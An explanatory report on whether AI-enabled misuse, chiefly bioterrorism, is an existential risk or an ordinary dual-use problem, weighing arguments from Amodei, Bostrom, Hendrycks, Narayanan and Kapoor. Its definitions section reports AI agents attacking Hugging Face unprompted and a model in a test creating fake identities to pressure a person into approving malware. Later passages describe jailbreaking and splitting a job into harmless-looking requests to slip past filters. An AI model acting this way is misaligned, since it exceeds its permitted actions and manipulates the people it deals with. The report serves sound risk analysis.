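# Is catastrophic misuse of widely available AI knowledge an existential risk or an ordinary dual-use problem?

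## Misuse, dual use and existential risk defined

People use AI systems to learn chemistry, fix software and plan experiments, and some of what they learn would also help someone build a weapon. Researchers, AI companies and governments disagree about how much harm could result once anyone can get such help.

Much of the disagreement is about one imagined case, in which a man with a grievance wants to kill a large number of strangers. He has no scientific training or accomplices, but he has an AI system that answers all his questions, fits the answers to the equipment he owns, and helps him work out why his last attempt failed. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the companies that make such systems, bases his argument on a person of this sort in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He reasons that mass killing takes both motive and ability, and that few people now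 have both. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate, a promising career and a great deal to lose, while the "disturbed loner" who would like to release one lacks the skill and the discipline. An AI system that walked him through the work step by step would make up for what he lacks.

People disagree about what happens next in the story. He might give up after a month, kill a dozen people, kill several million, or set off a catastrophe from which civilisation never recovers.

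### Misuse and misalignment

Misuse is harm that a person intends and an AI system helps cause. Misalignment is harm caused by an AI system pursuing aims its developers and users did not intend. The man with the grievance is a case of misuse, because his AI system does what he wants. Amodei separates the two by assuming, before he discusses misuse, that developers have already solved the problem of AI systems escaping human control. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, similarly distinguishes malicious use from malfunctions, which include loss of control.

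*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) groups accidents with misuse in one of two pathways by which AI might lead to human extinction. Under the stricter definition of misuse, a researcher who lets a pathogen escape by mistake has not misused anything, even if as many people die as in a deliberate attack. The difference matters for policy because checks on customers and their motives do little to prevent honest mistakes.

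Several AI incidents in 2026 resembled misuse but fall outside it because nobody wanted outsiders to come to harm. In July, roughly 700 OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that no human operator ordered the attack. The agents were working through a cybersecurity test, and OpenAI has since attributed the breach to misaligned behaviour. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) lists another case from the same summer. The UK AI Security Institute had set Anthropic's model Mythos 5 to break into a simulated network, and the model created fake identities to pressure a real person into approving malware. Critics of the industry blame many such events on the companies' own lax security, but that would not make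 them misuse either. The incidents are still evidence about capability, since an agent that can break into a company's servers without instructions could presumably also do so when instructed.

Amodei also distinguishes misuse for destruction from misuse for seizing power. A dictator or company that used AI to take control of a country would want to keep the technology to itself. So the worry about wide access is mainly about destruction, where the danger grows with the number of people who have the tool.

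### Existential risk and global catastrophe

Nick Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks* defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail" its potential. Bostrom classes a world war fought with conventional weapons, or a Nazi-style regime that lasted a decade, as "endurable" because humanity could eventually recover, though he adds that endurable does not mean acceptable. Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, as quoted in Convergence Analysis' *are existential risks just about humanity*, defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" and an existential risk as a risk that threatens that potential. Potential here means whatever people and their descendants could still go on to do, so extinction would end it, as would a collapse that no later generation reversed.

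A global catastrophe is serious worldwide harm from which recovery remains possible. There is no agreed numerical threshold for it, and laws and company policies use "catastrophic" for far smaller events.

Writers on AI often blur these terms. Swoboda and colleagues point to an article by Yoshua Bengio that appears to use "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms, and they find that critics of the idea of AI existential risk do much the same. They propose reserving "existential" mainly for extinction. That would be clearer, but it would exclude a plague that left scattered survivors with no prospect of rebuilding. The broader definition suits this report better because that is one of the outcomes people fear from misuse.

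About 8 billion people are alive today, so any claimed death toll also has a size as a share of humanity.

| Event | Deaths | Share of 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| Sarin attack on the Tokyo subway, 1995 | 14 | about 1 in 570 million |
| An attack that kills one million | 1 million | 0.0125% |
| An attack that kills ten million | 10 million | 0.125% |
| An attack that kills a hundred million | 100 million | 1.25% |
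| A pandemic as deadly, in proportion, as the influenza of 1918 | 240–480 million | 3–6% |
| A pandemic as deadly worldwide, in proportion, as the Black Death | 800 million | 10% |
| Death of 99 people in every 100 | 7.92 billion | 99% |
| Extinction | 8 billion | 100% |

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that Amodei cites as a rare example of a skilled group willing to kill at random, carried out the Tokyo attack, which killed 14 people. A million deaths would be about 70,000 times as many, and the death of everyone would be 8,000 times as many again. Evidence that AI could help an attacker get from 14 deaths to a million is little evidence that it could help one get from a million to everyone, and treating these two gaps as one causes a good deal of confusion.

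A death toll alone cannot settle whether a disaster is existential. If 99% of people died, some 80 million would remain, about as many as live in Germany, and whether the disaster was existential would depend on whether they could rebuild. The kind of weapon also matters. *Catastrophic AI misuse*, a profile from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, takes the danger of extinction from misuse seriously but says that even the most damaging cyberattack would not come close to causing it. On this view, a cyberattack could become existential only through something else, such as access to a nuclear arsenal.

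### Dual use, uplift and marginal risk

Knowledge or a tool is dual-use if it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. A method for finding flaws in software helps both the engineer who fixes them and the thief who exploits them. Bengio and colleagues mention a program built to make molecules less toxic, which researchers modified with trivial changes to make them more toxic. Dual use makes rules hard to write. Most of the laboratory help that someone planning an attack needs is also needed by honest students, so a system that refused it based on the topic alone would refuse both.

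In discussions of dual use, uplift is how much AI improves a person's ability to do a task, compared with the tools they already had, usually the internet. Marginal risk is the risk a technology adds beyond what existing technologies allow.

To take invented numbers, suppose that 1,000 people a year would attempt some attack with the internet alone, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. The expected number of successful attacks is then one a year. If AI doubles each person's chance, the expected number rises to two, so the marginal risk from AI is one extra attack a year. But AI might also draw in people who would never have tried. If the number of attempts triples as well, the expected number is 3,000 × 2/1,000, or six, and the marginal risk is five. An experiment that measures only how much better volunteers perform with a chatbot would miss the increase in attempts.

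### Raising the floor and raising the ceiling

AI may let more people cause harm that only experts could cause before, and it may let experts cause worse harm than anyone could before. Jonas Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, links each effect to a different kind of software.

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn from enormous amounts of text, including scientific papers and discussion forums. Sandbrink expects them mainly to raise the floor, which he describes as lowering barriers. A search engine returns documents, while a language model can combine many documents, explain them at the reader's level, and point out a difficulty the reader did not know to ask about. The trained virologist in charge of Aum Shinrikyo's biological work failed at a key step even with written protocols. Sandbrink thinks he might have succeeded with an assistant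 that gave him tailored instructions and helped him find his mistakes.

The obstacle in that story is tacit knowledge, the skill and judgement gained by practice that written instructions do not fully convey. Some of it is physical, like the feel of handling a pipette, and Sandbrink doubts that a chatbot can help much with that part. He thinks a chatbot might help more with the undocumented tweaks that make a protocol work, because an experienced colleague could put them into words.

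Biological design tools learn from biological data instead of prose, and they produce designs for proteins or other biological agents. A novice would get little from one, because someone must still make the agent and test whether it works. But the tools could increase the maximum harm experts could cause. Sandbrink fears that they might one day yield pathogens substantially worse than anything in nature, including some that could pose an existential threat. He also considers terrorism with such a pathogen improbable, since very few people would want to commit it and the design work would take considerable skill, time and money. Better design could also remove one reason for restraint by governments, which have built biological weapons and then left them unused partly because the effects were so hard to predict or confine.

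Without either kind of software, a small number of actors can cause large-scale harm. Language models alone would give existing capabilities to many more people, while design tools alone would let the small number cause greater harm. Together, they could let many people cause greater harm. Sandbrink uses this to illustrate what might happen without safeguards, and he called most of the risks speculative when he wrote.

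The two kinds of software have since become harder to tell apart. According to Bengio and colleagues, general-purpose AI agents can now operate specialised biological tools for users who type requests in ordinary language. Scientists have also used a biological AI model to generate a heavily modified virus that infects bacteria, not people. It is unclear how much the chat interfaces help novices, because hardly anyone has studied it. Many AI-generated designs still fail when tested.

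### What "widely available" means

Most people use AI through a public chatbot. The company that built the model runs it on its own machines, so it can train the model to refuse certain requests, filter inputs and outputs, and close a customer's account. Bengio and colleagues report that several large developers added such safeguards to new models in 2025, after their own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons. Users sometimes get round the safeguards by rewording a request, which is known as jailbreaking.

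An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Users can run it offline, where no company sees their questions. Sandbrink points out that once developers publish a model's weights, other people can remove the safeguards and share the altered version. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones, and arguments about defence depend heavily on the size of that gap.

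Most biological AI tools are already open. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 of them in which only 3% had any safeguards. In another study, 23% of the highest-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source, so about one in seven of the highest-performing tools had both high misuse potential and fully open source code.

80,000 Hours also lists model theft as a way to gain access, but its profile rates terrorists and rogue states as less likely than large companies and major governments to control AI that can create new weapons of mass destruction. If that is right, individuals with a grievance should not be the main concern.

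How much access matters also depends on the defences an attacker faces. Nonproliferation means preventing harm by restricting who can obtain a capability, while resilience is society's capacity to block, withstand and recover from attacks, whatever tools the attackers have. The choice between these approaches depends heavily on the offence-defence balance, which is whether a given capability helps attackers or defenders more. A tool that finds software flaws may favour defenders if they use it first, but a tool that designs pathogens may not.

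### The two claims

The existential claim is that wide access to capable AI could let people who intend harm cause human extinction, or a collapse from which humanity never recovers its potential, even if every AI system does what its user asks. The ordinary dual-use claim is that such misuse is similar in kind to the misuse of earlier technologies, and that the same kinds of defences can keep the harm to a similar scale.

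The existential claim and the dual-use claim cannot both be true, but both can be false. Suppose the worst that misuse could ever do were a pandemic that killed 100 million people before vaccines stopped it, and the world recovered within a generation. The existential claim would be false because the harm to humanity would not be permanent. The dual-use claim would also be false, because the familiar defences would have failed and no private group has ever killed on anything like that scale. Amodei's main worry is a catastrophe of this kind, with casualties "potentially in the millions or more". The low end of that range is about 0.01 per cent of humanity, although he also raises a more speculative danger to all life on Earth.

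An argument against one claim is therefore not an argument for the other. Even if no plague could kill everyone, vaccines and laboratory checks might still be inadequate, and an attack that killed a million people would not show that civilisation can end that way.

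## The case that misuse could end civilisation

In his Wired magazine essay *Why the future doesn't need us*, Bill Joy (2000), then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, considered whether new technology might lead to human extinction. He compared the weapons of the twentieth century with three technologies he expected to shape the twenty-first: genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (building things at the scale of molecules). Nuclear weapons had needed rare materials and closely guarded information, and chemical and biological weapons had usually needed large programmes. Joy thought individuals and small groups would be able to misuse the new technologies without any of these. He wrote that "knowledge alone will enable the use of them" and called the danger "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

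Joy was thinking of people like Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who had killed three people in a 17-year bombing campaign and badly injured a friend of Joy's. Joy remembered a novel in which a molecular biologist, driven mad by the murder of his family, releases a plague in revenge, and he thought it lucky that Kaczynski was a mathematician rather than a molecular biologist.

Joy thought a breakthrough that would allow molecular machines to build almost anything was likely within 20 years, and it has not come. Genetic engineering did get cheaper and easier. But Joy's phrase "knowledge alone" leaves out tacit knowledge, the practical skill that Kaczynski could not have got from virology journals. People who make Joy's argument today think AI can supply much of that skill.

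### The urn and the easy bomb

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) turned the worry into a general claim about technology. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones do moderate harm or have mixed effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck, since people have never been especially careful about what they invent and cannot put a ball back.

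For his main example, Bostrom asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough to make a nuclear bomb. In reality, after the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, physicists found that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Both are very hard to produce, and today only nine states have nuclear weapons.

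Szilard would have wanted to keep the discovery secret, but to persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he would have had to tell them why. If he had convinced President Roosevelt and the government had banned nuclear physics outside secure laboratories, some of the dismissed physicists would have guessed the reason, and scientists in other countries would have made the discovery themselves. Governments might then have tried to confiscate glass and batteries, which are everywhere. In Bostrom's optimistic version, attackers destroy many cities, and the survivors live without glass or electricity under constant surveillance. In his pessimistic version, societies split into factions that fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build another bomb.

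In the pessimistic version, survivors would remember how to make the bomb, so if civilisation recovered far enough to make sheet glass and electricity, people could make bombs again and it could collapse again. Most accounts of misuse describe one disaster and leave open whether civilisation recovers. Bostrom's bears directly on whether misuse could be existential because it describes how a single piece of knowledge could prevent recovery indefinitely. This would happen only if the weapon were simple enough to make after industry had collapsed. The glass-and-battery bomb is simple enough, but a pathogen designed with AI and made with commercial laboratory supplies might not be, because the collapse would probably destroy the AI and the suppliers too.

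Bostrom's hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation "extremely likely", unless the world has moved far enough out of what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". The condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing illegal things, even things that more than 99% of people strongly oppose.
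- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, above all where countries see vital security interests at stake.
- People and governments have a wide range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

The remedies he considers, intensive surveillance and stronger global governance, target the first two features because he sees little hope of changing the third.

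Bostrom defines "devastation" as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. Fifteen per cent of 8 billion is 1.2 billion people, which would be the worst disaster in history but would leave 6.8 billion alive. He defines a separate existential version of the hypothesis but uses the lower threshold for most of the paper, because people might accept drastic measures to prevent much less than extinction. He doesn't claim to have proved even the weaker version, so the paper shouldn't be cited as proof that misuse could end humanity. He calls the weaker version an open question, and adds that it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

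### Four kinds of vulnerability

Bostrom describes four ways a technology could devastate civilisation. Deliberate misuse by individuals falls under what he calls Type-1, or "easy nukes", where a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the few people who want destruction are enough to make devastation extremely likely.

The other three types don't depend on such people. In Type-2a, "safe first strike", powerful actors have strong reasons to use a devastating weapon, as they would in a nuclear stand-off where whichever side fires first survives. In Type-2b, "worse global warming", a great many people each do slight damage for ordinary reasons like saving money, and the damage adds up. In Type-0, "surprising strangelets", a technology that seemed safe accidentally destroys civilisation. Bostrom takes the name from an imagined physics experiment that converts the planet into an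 exotic form of matter.

A motive that few people have is dangerous only if many people have the means to act on it. If one in a million of those able to launch a nuclear strike would do so without a normal reason, the world can tolerate the risk from a handful of nuclear states, but it could not tolerate the risk if millions of people each had a bomb.

Type-1 vulnerabilities also involve a trade-off between ease and destructiveness. Bostrom imagines a world in which five semi-skilled people can build one small, bulky nuclear device in a year. Terrorism would get much worse, but the great majority of cities might survive. He then supposes that the same team could spend the year making a biological agent that could kill billions from a single point of release. The work is no easier, but destroying civilisation would take one successful group instead of hundreds, and he thinks it would probably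 fall within a few years.

### The argument in five premises

Neither Joy's essay nor Bostrom's definition depends on AI assistants. Later writers supplied that part. With it in place, the argument goes as follows:

1. Knowledge exists, or someone will find it, that would let a small group do harm from which civilisation could not recover.
2. AI will give many more people that knowledge in a form they can use.
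3. Some of those people want mass death.
4. Defences will lag behind attacks.
5. One successful attack is enough.

If all five premises hold and access stays wide, the end of civilisation becomes likely sooner or later, even though every AI system does what its user asks. The scale of the disaster depends entirely on the harm described in the first premise. If that premise said "the death of millions" instead of "harm from which civilisation could not recover", the same reasoning would lead to a terrible attack that civilisation survives. People who agree about AI, motives and defence can therefore still disagree about extinction.

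In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and access to technology to create new pathogens. A few decades ago, only a handful of top scientists could synthesise a virus. They argue that the chance of an engineered pandemic that kills "millions, perhaps billions" is proportional to the number of people with this ability, and that AI assistants could increase that number, and therefore the risk, by orders of magnitude.

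People who make this case argue that one reckless person or group could be enough to cause a catastrophe, just as one malicious one could. Suppose that many research groups each have an AI model that can do advanced biology, and all but one decide that publishing it would be too dangerous. The remaining group thinks the medical benefits are worth the risk and puts its model online. The most optimistic group has decided for everyone, and the others cannot undo the release if someone later uses the model to make a weapon.

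### The arithmetic of access

Suppose each capable person has a 1 in 100 million chance of attempting an attack in any year. If *p* is that chance and *N* is the number of capable people, the chance of at least one attempt in a year is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. For 30,000 people, this is about 0.03%, or one attempt every 3,300 years on average. For 30 million people, it is about 26%, or one attempt every 3.3 years on average.

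Of these inputs, only the 30,000 is an estimate of a real quantity. The 30 million is a thousandfold increase chosen to illustrate "orders of magnitude", and the motive rate is also invented, though it is not absurd. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an apocalyptic residual that no punishment would deter. If exactly one in a million did, and each had a 1% chance of acting in a given year, the yearly rate would be 1 in 100 million. There would probably be no such person among 30,000 experts, but about 30 among 30 million people.

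The formula assumes that people decide independently and that the newcomers are as likely to attack as the experts. The table keeps the first assumption but relaxes the second. Its last column also assumes that nothing changes for ten years.

| Capable people | Yearly chance that each one attacks | Chance of at least one attempt in a year | Chance in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 1 in 100 million | 0.03% | 0.3% |
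| 30 million | 1 in 1 billion | 3% | 26% |
| 30 million | 1 in 100 million | 26% | 95% |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 95% | nearly 100% |

Amodei's contrast between the virologist and the disturbed loner is a reason to expect a higher rate among the newcomers. One objection is that many known terrorists were fairly well educated. Amodei attributes this to selection, since if an attack takes great ability, nearly everyone who succeeds will have it, however rare the motive is among able people. He predicts that once AI reduces the ability required, less able people with the motive will begin to act, as they already do in crimes that take little skill, such as school shootings.

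The rate could also be lower. Amodei thinks the best objection to his own view is the gap between what people could do and what they choose to do. A contagious weapon may well infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular enemies, and does not suit the military-style fantasies of many violent people. An attack would also take months of careful work, and most disturbed people lack the patience. Amodei replies that this is "very flimsy protection", because motives can change for any reason and organised terrorists like the 9/11 hijackers have shown great patience. He would still bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible, but he considers the risk serious when it accumulates across millions of people and several years.

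It is also doubtful that attempts are independent. Amodei observes that mass murderers follow fashions. Serial killing was common in the 1970s and 1980s and mass shootings spread later, with no change in technology to explain the shift. If attackers copy one another, attempts will cluster. For a given average number of attempts, clustering makes both years with none and years with several more likely. Several attempts in one year would be harder for hospitals and police to cope with than the same number spread out.

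The absence of such attacks so far is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Suppose that 30,000 people had been capable for 20 years and that each had a 1 in 1 million chance of attempting an attack each year, which is 100 times the rate assumed above. There would still be about a 55% chance that none of them had tried. At the same rate, 30 million capable people would make about 30 attempts a year. The absence of attacks by a small group of experts is therefore consistent both with serious danger if the group grows and with a motive so rare that growth would hardly matter.

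To end civilisation, an attempt would also have to succeed and do enough damage. If one attempt in ten succeeded, the 30 million people would carry out a successful attack in about 3% of years. If one success in a hundred then destroyed civilisation, the yearly risk of that would be about 0.03%, or 3% over a century. Toby Ord gives a similar figure, which his critics dispute, of 1 in 30 for existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics in the next hundred years, but the match is a coincidence because the inputs here are made up. If only one success in ten thousand destroyed civilisation, the risk over a century would be about 0.03%. People who hold this view care so much about access because multiplying the number of capable people by a thousand multiplies any of these small risks by nearly a thousand, though this does not establish how large the risk was to begin with.

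### Why self-replicating agents get most of the attention

Joy thought the products of genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics were dangerous because they could copy themselves. "A bomb is blown up only once," he wrote, whereas one self-copying machine can become many. With a bomb or a poison, an attacker who wants twice as many victims needs roughly twice as much material and twice as many chances to use it. With a contagious disease, the victims infect others without further effort from the attacker. If every infected person infected two others, 33 doublings would take a single case past 8 billion. No real epidemic keeps doubling like that, since people recover, die or stay at home, but the initial release can still be very small compared with the eventual harm.

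Copying also puts defenders under time pressure. Hendrycks and his co-authors point to the omicron variant of the coronavirus, which infected a quarter of the United States and half of Europe within 100 days of its detection. Amodei describes an asymmetry between attack and defence. A pathogen spreads by itself, while detection, vaccination and treatment require organising huge numbers of people, so much of the damage comes first unless the response is extremely fast. He thinks better technology might eventually favour defence. Existing checks on attackers are also patchy. He cites a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study in which 36 of 38 gene-synthesis companies filled an order they should have caught.

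Omicron is evidence that a pathogen can spread quickly, but the argument also requires one that kills a very large share of the people it infects, and keeps doing so while people avoid one another. Hendrycks and colleagues say that engineered pathogens could be deadlier and more transmissible than natural ones. They mention the Black Death, which by their figures killed the equivalent of 4 billion people today, or about half of humanity. Other estimates put the worldwide share nearer 10%. Even by the higher figure, about half of humanity survived, so extinction would take a disease without precedent in recorded history.

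Computer viruses also copy themselves, but Joy thought the worst they could do was disable a machine or a network. Amodei also ranks cyberattacks below biological attacks, partly because they are much less likely to kill people and partly because he is more hopeful that defenders can keep up.

The most extreme possibility Amodei raises is mirror life, a hypothetical form of life built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary organisms. It is possible that nothing on Earth could digest it, so in the worst case it could crowd out all other life. In 2024 a group of prominent scientists published a letter warning against creating it, and the accompanying report said that mirror bacteria might be possible within "the next one to few decades". Amodei worries that an AI model far more powerful than today's could shorten that time and help someone create mirror life. He acknowledges that scientists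 are deeply uncertain about whether anyone could make such organisms and what they would do.

### How AI differs from a library

Amodei thinks attackers could never find everything they needed on Google, though he says sceptics claimed in 2023 that they could. Anyone can download genomes, but some key steps and a great deal of practical know-how are not available online. He worries most about AI giving an attacker long, patient help, more than about any particular fact it might provide. He compares this to technical support, where someone who knows nothing about computers describes a problem, tries the expert's suggestions, and reports back. For a weapon, the exchange might last weeks or months.

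Someone whose experiment fails can answer an AI system's questions about what happened and get a suggested cause, which a library book can't provide. The system can also fit its explanation to the user and raise problems the user did not know to ask about, both of which Sandbrink described. For example, someone who asks about one stage of a project may learn that they made a mistake at an earlier one.

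This view of the danger also affects what counts as a failure of safeguards. Amodei says his company's filters are meant to block extended, step-by-step help, so one leaked fact matters much less than a trick that works across a whole project. He is replying to people who trick a chatbot into revealing a single dangerous fact and believe they have defeated its protections.

Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest that future systems may work out techniques that appear nowhere on the internet. If so, censoring dangerous publications would achieve little. Amodei's definition of powerful AI includes systems that can order materials, direct experiments and work unsupervised for weeks. An attacker with such a system would need less skill and less of the patience that Amodei expects most disturbed people to lack. The attacker would still need a laboratory, money and some way to avoid notice.

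### Who claims extinction and who claims mass death

Joy writes openly about human extinction and quotes the philosopher John Leslie, who put the risk at 30% or more. But Joy also worried about laboratory accidents and robots that might replace humanity, so neither his conclusion nor Leslie's figure is about misuse alone.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside say that engineered pandemics "could constitute an existential threat to humanity", but the story they use to illustrate this is milder. An extremist group that has failed for years to make a virus succeeds with the help of a company's biological AI model that has leaked onto the internet. The virus spreads unnoticed for months and kills millions, and they leave open whether anyone ever contains it. They also use a milder term, "global catastrophe", when they summarise the danger from bioterrorism.

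Hendrycks later wrote about the same threat in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who founded the AI data company Scale AI. They warn that "capable AI hackers and virologists" would make it easier for rogue actors to cause catastrophe. They compare AI with nuclear, chemical and biological technology, and conclude that governments should keep advanced chips and models away from terrorists, much as they do with uranium. Attacks that once only great powers could carry out would be reason enough for such a policy, even without a risk of extinction.

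Amodei's main claim is also about mass death, from an attack that kills millions. Mirror life is the only form of misuse he links to the end of all life.

Bostrom gives a reason to think that a technology able to kill millions might be able to kill everyone. Suppose a new technology lets an average person kill at least a million people, but nobody knows in advance how destructive it will be. He suggests treating each order of magnitude as about equally likely, so that the toll could as easily be a million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion, or every human alive. If those were the only five possibilities, the chance of extinction would be one in five. Anyone who accepted this reasoning and took seriously the millions of deaths Amodei describes could not dismiss extinction.

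But an even spread is a starting point for someone who knows nothing about the technology, and people know a good deal about disease. A pathogen that has killed a billion people still has to reach islands, remote villages and people in isolation to kill everyone, and each further step may be harder than the last. Bostrom's suggestion is about unknown inventions in general, so it is a weak guide to any particular weapon.

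### Which premises evidence can test

The argument assumes that knowledge dangerous enough to end civilisation already exists or will be discovered. Biologists can study how lethality, spread and immunity limit one another, and historians can study how societies recovered from past plagues, but no ethical experiment could go much further. The prediction about future discoveries is also very hard to refute, because even a thousand safe discoveries would not show that no catastrophic one remains.

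Whether one attack is enough depends on how destructive the weapon is, so this premise needs little separate testing once that is known. It is true almost by definition for an agent that could kill billions from one release, but false for a bomb that destroys one city.

The motive premise is an empirical claim with little evidence for or against it. Researchers can count past plots and study why some groups wanted weapons of mass destruction and others did not, but they cannot test what would happen if 30 million people gained the ability to start a plague. Past restraint among experts is weak evidence of how people who have never had the choice would act.

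Defence is easier to measure. Investigators can place test orders with gene-synthesis companies and count how many they fill, and health agencies can time how long it takes to detect an outbreak and make a vaccine. These tests measure the present balance between attack and defence, which may shift as both sides get better AI.

The claim that AI gives many more people usable skill is the easiest to test directly by experiment. Researchers can ask beginners to do harmless laboratory work, give an AI system to half of them and only the internet to the rest, and compare how many succeed.

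## The case that misuse is an ordinary dual-use problem

Nearly all of those who see misuse as an ordinary dual-use problem accept that AI will help some attackers. But they doubt that this help will lead to disasters on a new scale, and they think the AI model is usually the wrong place to stop an attack. The fullest version of the argument is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University.

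### What "normal" means

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal technology", like electricity and the internet. They mean that it is a tool people can keep under control without drastic policies, and that it will probably change society gradually, as earlier inventions did. They still expect it to do a lot of damage, including mass surveillance, heavy job losses in some occupations and the decline of the free press. They also accept that the risk of bioweapons is real and that bioterrorists will probably find some use for language models.

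They present this as the median outcome and give no probabilities, so their view doesn't rule out a much worse one. Suppose someone gave AI a 95% chance of turning out normal and a 5% chance of letting a terrorist end civilisation. That person's median outcome would be normal, but few people would call the risk ordinary.

In the best-known part of the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor compare the slow adoption of AI to that of electricity. Electricity barely showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers before it did them much good. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for at most 3.5% of working hours.

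Even strong evidence that companies are slow to adopt AI is almost no guide to whether attackers will be. A terrorist has no regulator to satisfy and no workforce to retrain, as Kapoor and Narayanan say in a 2026 essay for the same institute. Their argument about misuse rests instead on the offence-defence balance and on society's ability to strengthen its defences.

### Why they would put defences elsewhere

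Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a criminal who uses AI to break into a company. He scans social media for employees who have revealed a lot about themselves, writes each of them a convincing email, and uses the passwords they give away. Most of these tasks look innocent on their own. A request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether it is for marketing or fraud, and only the criminal knows how the tasks fit together. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that trying to build a model nobody can misuse is like trying to build a computer nobody can use for bad things. Filters loose enough not to frustrate honest users would fail against anyone who split a job into harmless-looking parts.

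Narayanan and Kapoor would rather strengthen the defences an attacker meets later. The defences against fraudulent email are spam filters, browser warnings and staff training, which work whether a person or a machine wrote the message. The defences against bioweapons are checks on people who buy dangerous materials or order synthetic DNA. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk, since information about bioweapons is already online and the existing defences will also work against attackers who use AI.

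A supplier who turns away a suspicious customer stops him, whoever advised him. But if more people try, more attacks can get through even when the defence works equally well against each attacker. A check that stops 99% of attempts will miss one out of 100, but 100 out of 10,000. The comparison with the internet also leaves out Amodei's main concern, which is AI helping an attacker troubleshoot patiently for weeks rather than just supplying facts.

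The email example also involves a competent criminal. The internet security specialist Eric Rescorla (2026) agrees that preventing misuse by sophisticated users is impractical. Amodei's disturbed loner is not sophisticated, and he could not disguise a weapons project as a series of innocent questions because he would not know the steps. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that training models to refuse harmful requests creates some friction for casual attackers, and the existential argument rests on how many such people there are. Refusals may therefore be most useful against them, at least while they have to use a model whose safeguards still work.

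An attacker may not have to get past an open-weight model's safeguards himself, since other people can share copies without them. But Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to run or modify, so for now they expect well-resourced attackers to benefit most.

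### The marginal-risk test

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method for assessing how much open-weight models add to the risk of misuse beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. Its six steps come from threat analysis in computer security. One of the paper's worked examples is the use of AI to find flaws in software.

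| Step | What the analyst must establish | Kapoor and colleagues' answer for automated flaw-finding |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Who might attack, how, and with what resources | Lone hackers, small groups or states could look for flaws to exploit |
| 2. Existing risk | How much of this happens without open-weight models | Attackers need only one flaw, and skilled ones have long used automated tools |
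| 3. Existing defences | What already protects people | Companies layer their security, scan their own software and pay outsiders who report flaws |
| 4. Marginal risk | What open-weight models add | There was no known case of attackers using them successfully for this |
| 5. Ease of defence | How defenders could respond to the added risk | Defenders can use the same models and have better access to their own systems |
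| 6. Uncertainty | Which assumptions the answer depends on | Defenders keep access to the best tools and invest in them, and better models do not greatly change the offence-defence balance |

They judged the marginal risk to be low. They reached a very different conclusion when they applied the same six steps to fake sexual images of real people. Photoshop had made such images possible for years, but open-weight models let people with no skill produce them, and users could adapt a model to depict a particular person. There were already many victims. The models could run on a laptop or phone, so there was no practical way to take them back.

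Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had left out or only partly covered some of the steps. The study of biological risk, for instance, did not establish how much risk there was without open-weight models. They stress that such gaps don't make a study wrong, but do mean that it can't by itself show an increase in risk. They concluded that the research was insufficient to determine the marginal risk for most kinds of misuse, so people who cite them as having shown that it is small overstate their conclusion.

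The 2024 judgement in the last row of the table is now less certain. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) reports that large companies that tried it early warned that it could undermine the security of critical American infrastructure. Mythos is not an open-weight model, so it does not refute the 2024 judgement, but it does weaken the assumption that the balance is stable.

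Kapoor and Narayanan reply that machines have for years been better than people at finding software flaws. Fuzzers, which feed software odd inputs until something breaks, have long been free to download, and defenders made them standard tools. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier changes were rough. When computer worms and viruses first spread across the internet, 15-year-olds could knock leading shopping sites and search engines offline. But people fixed the problem with better software and faster repairs, without restricting access to computers.

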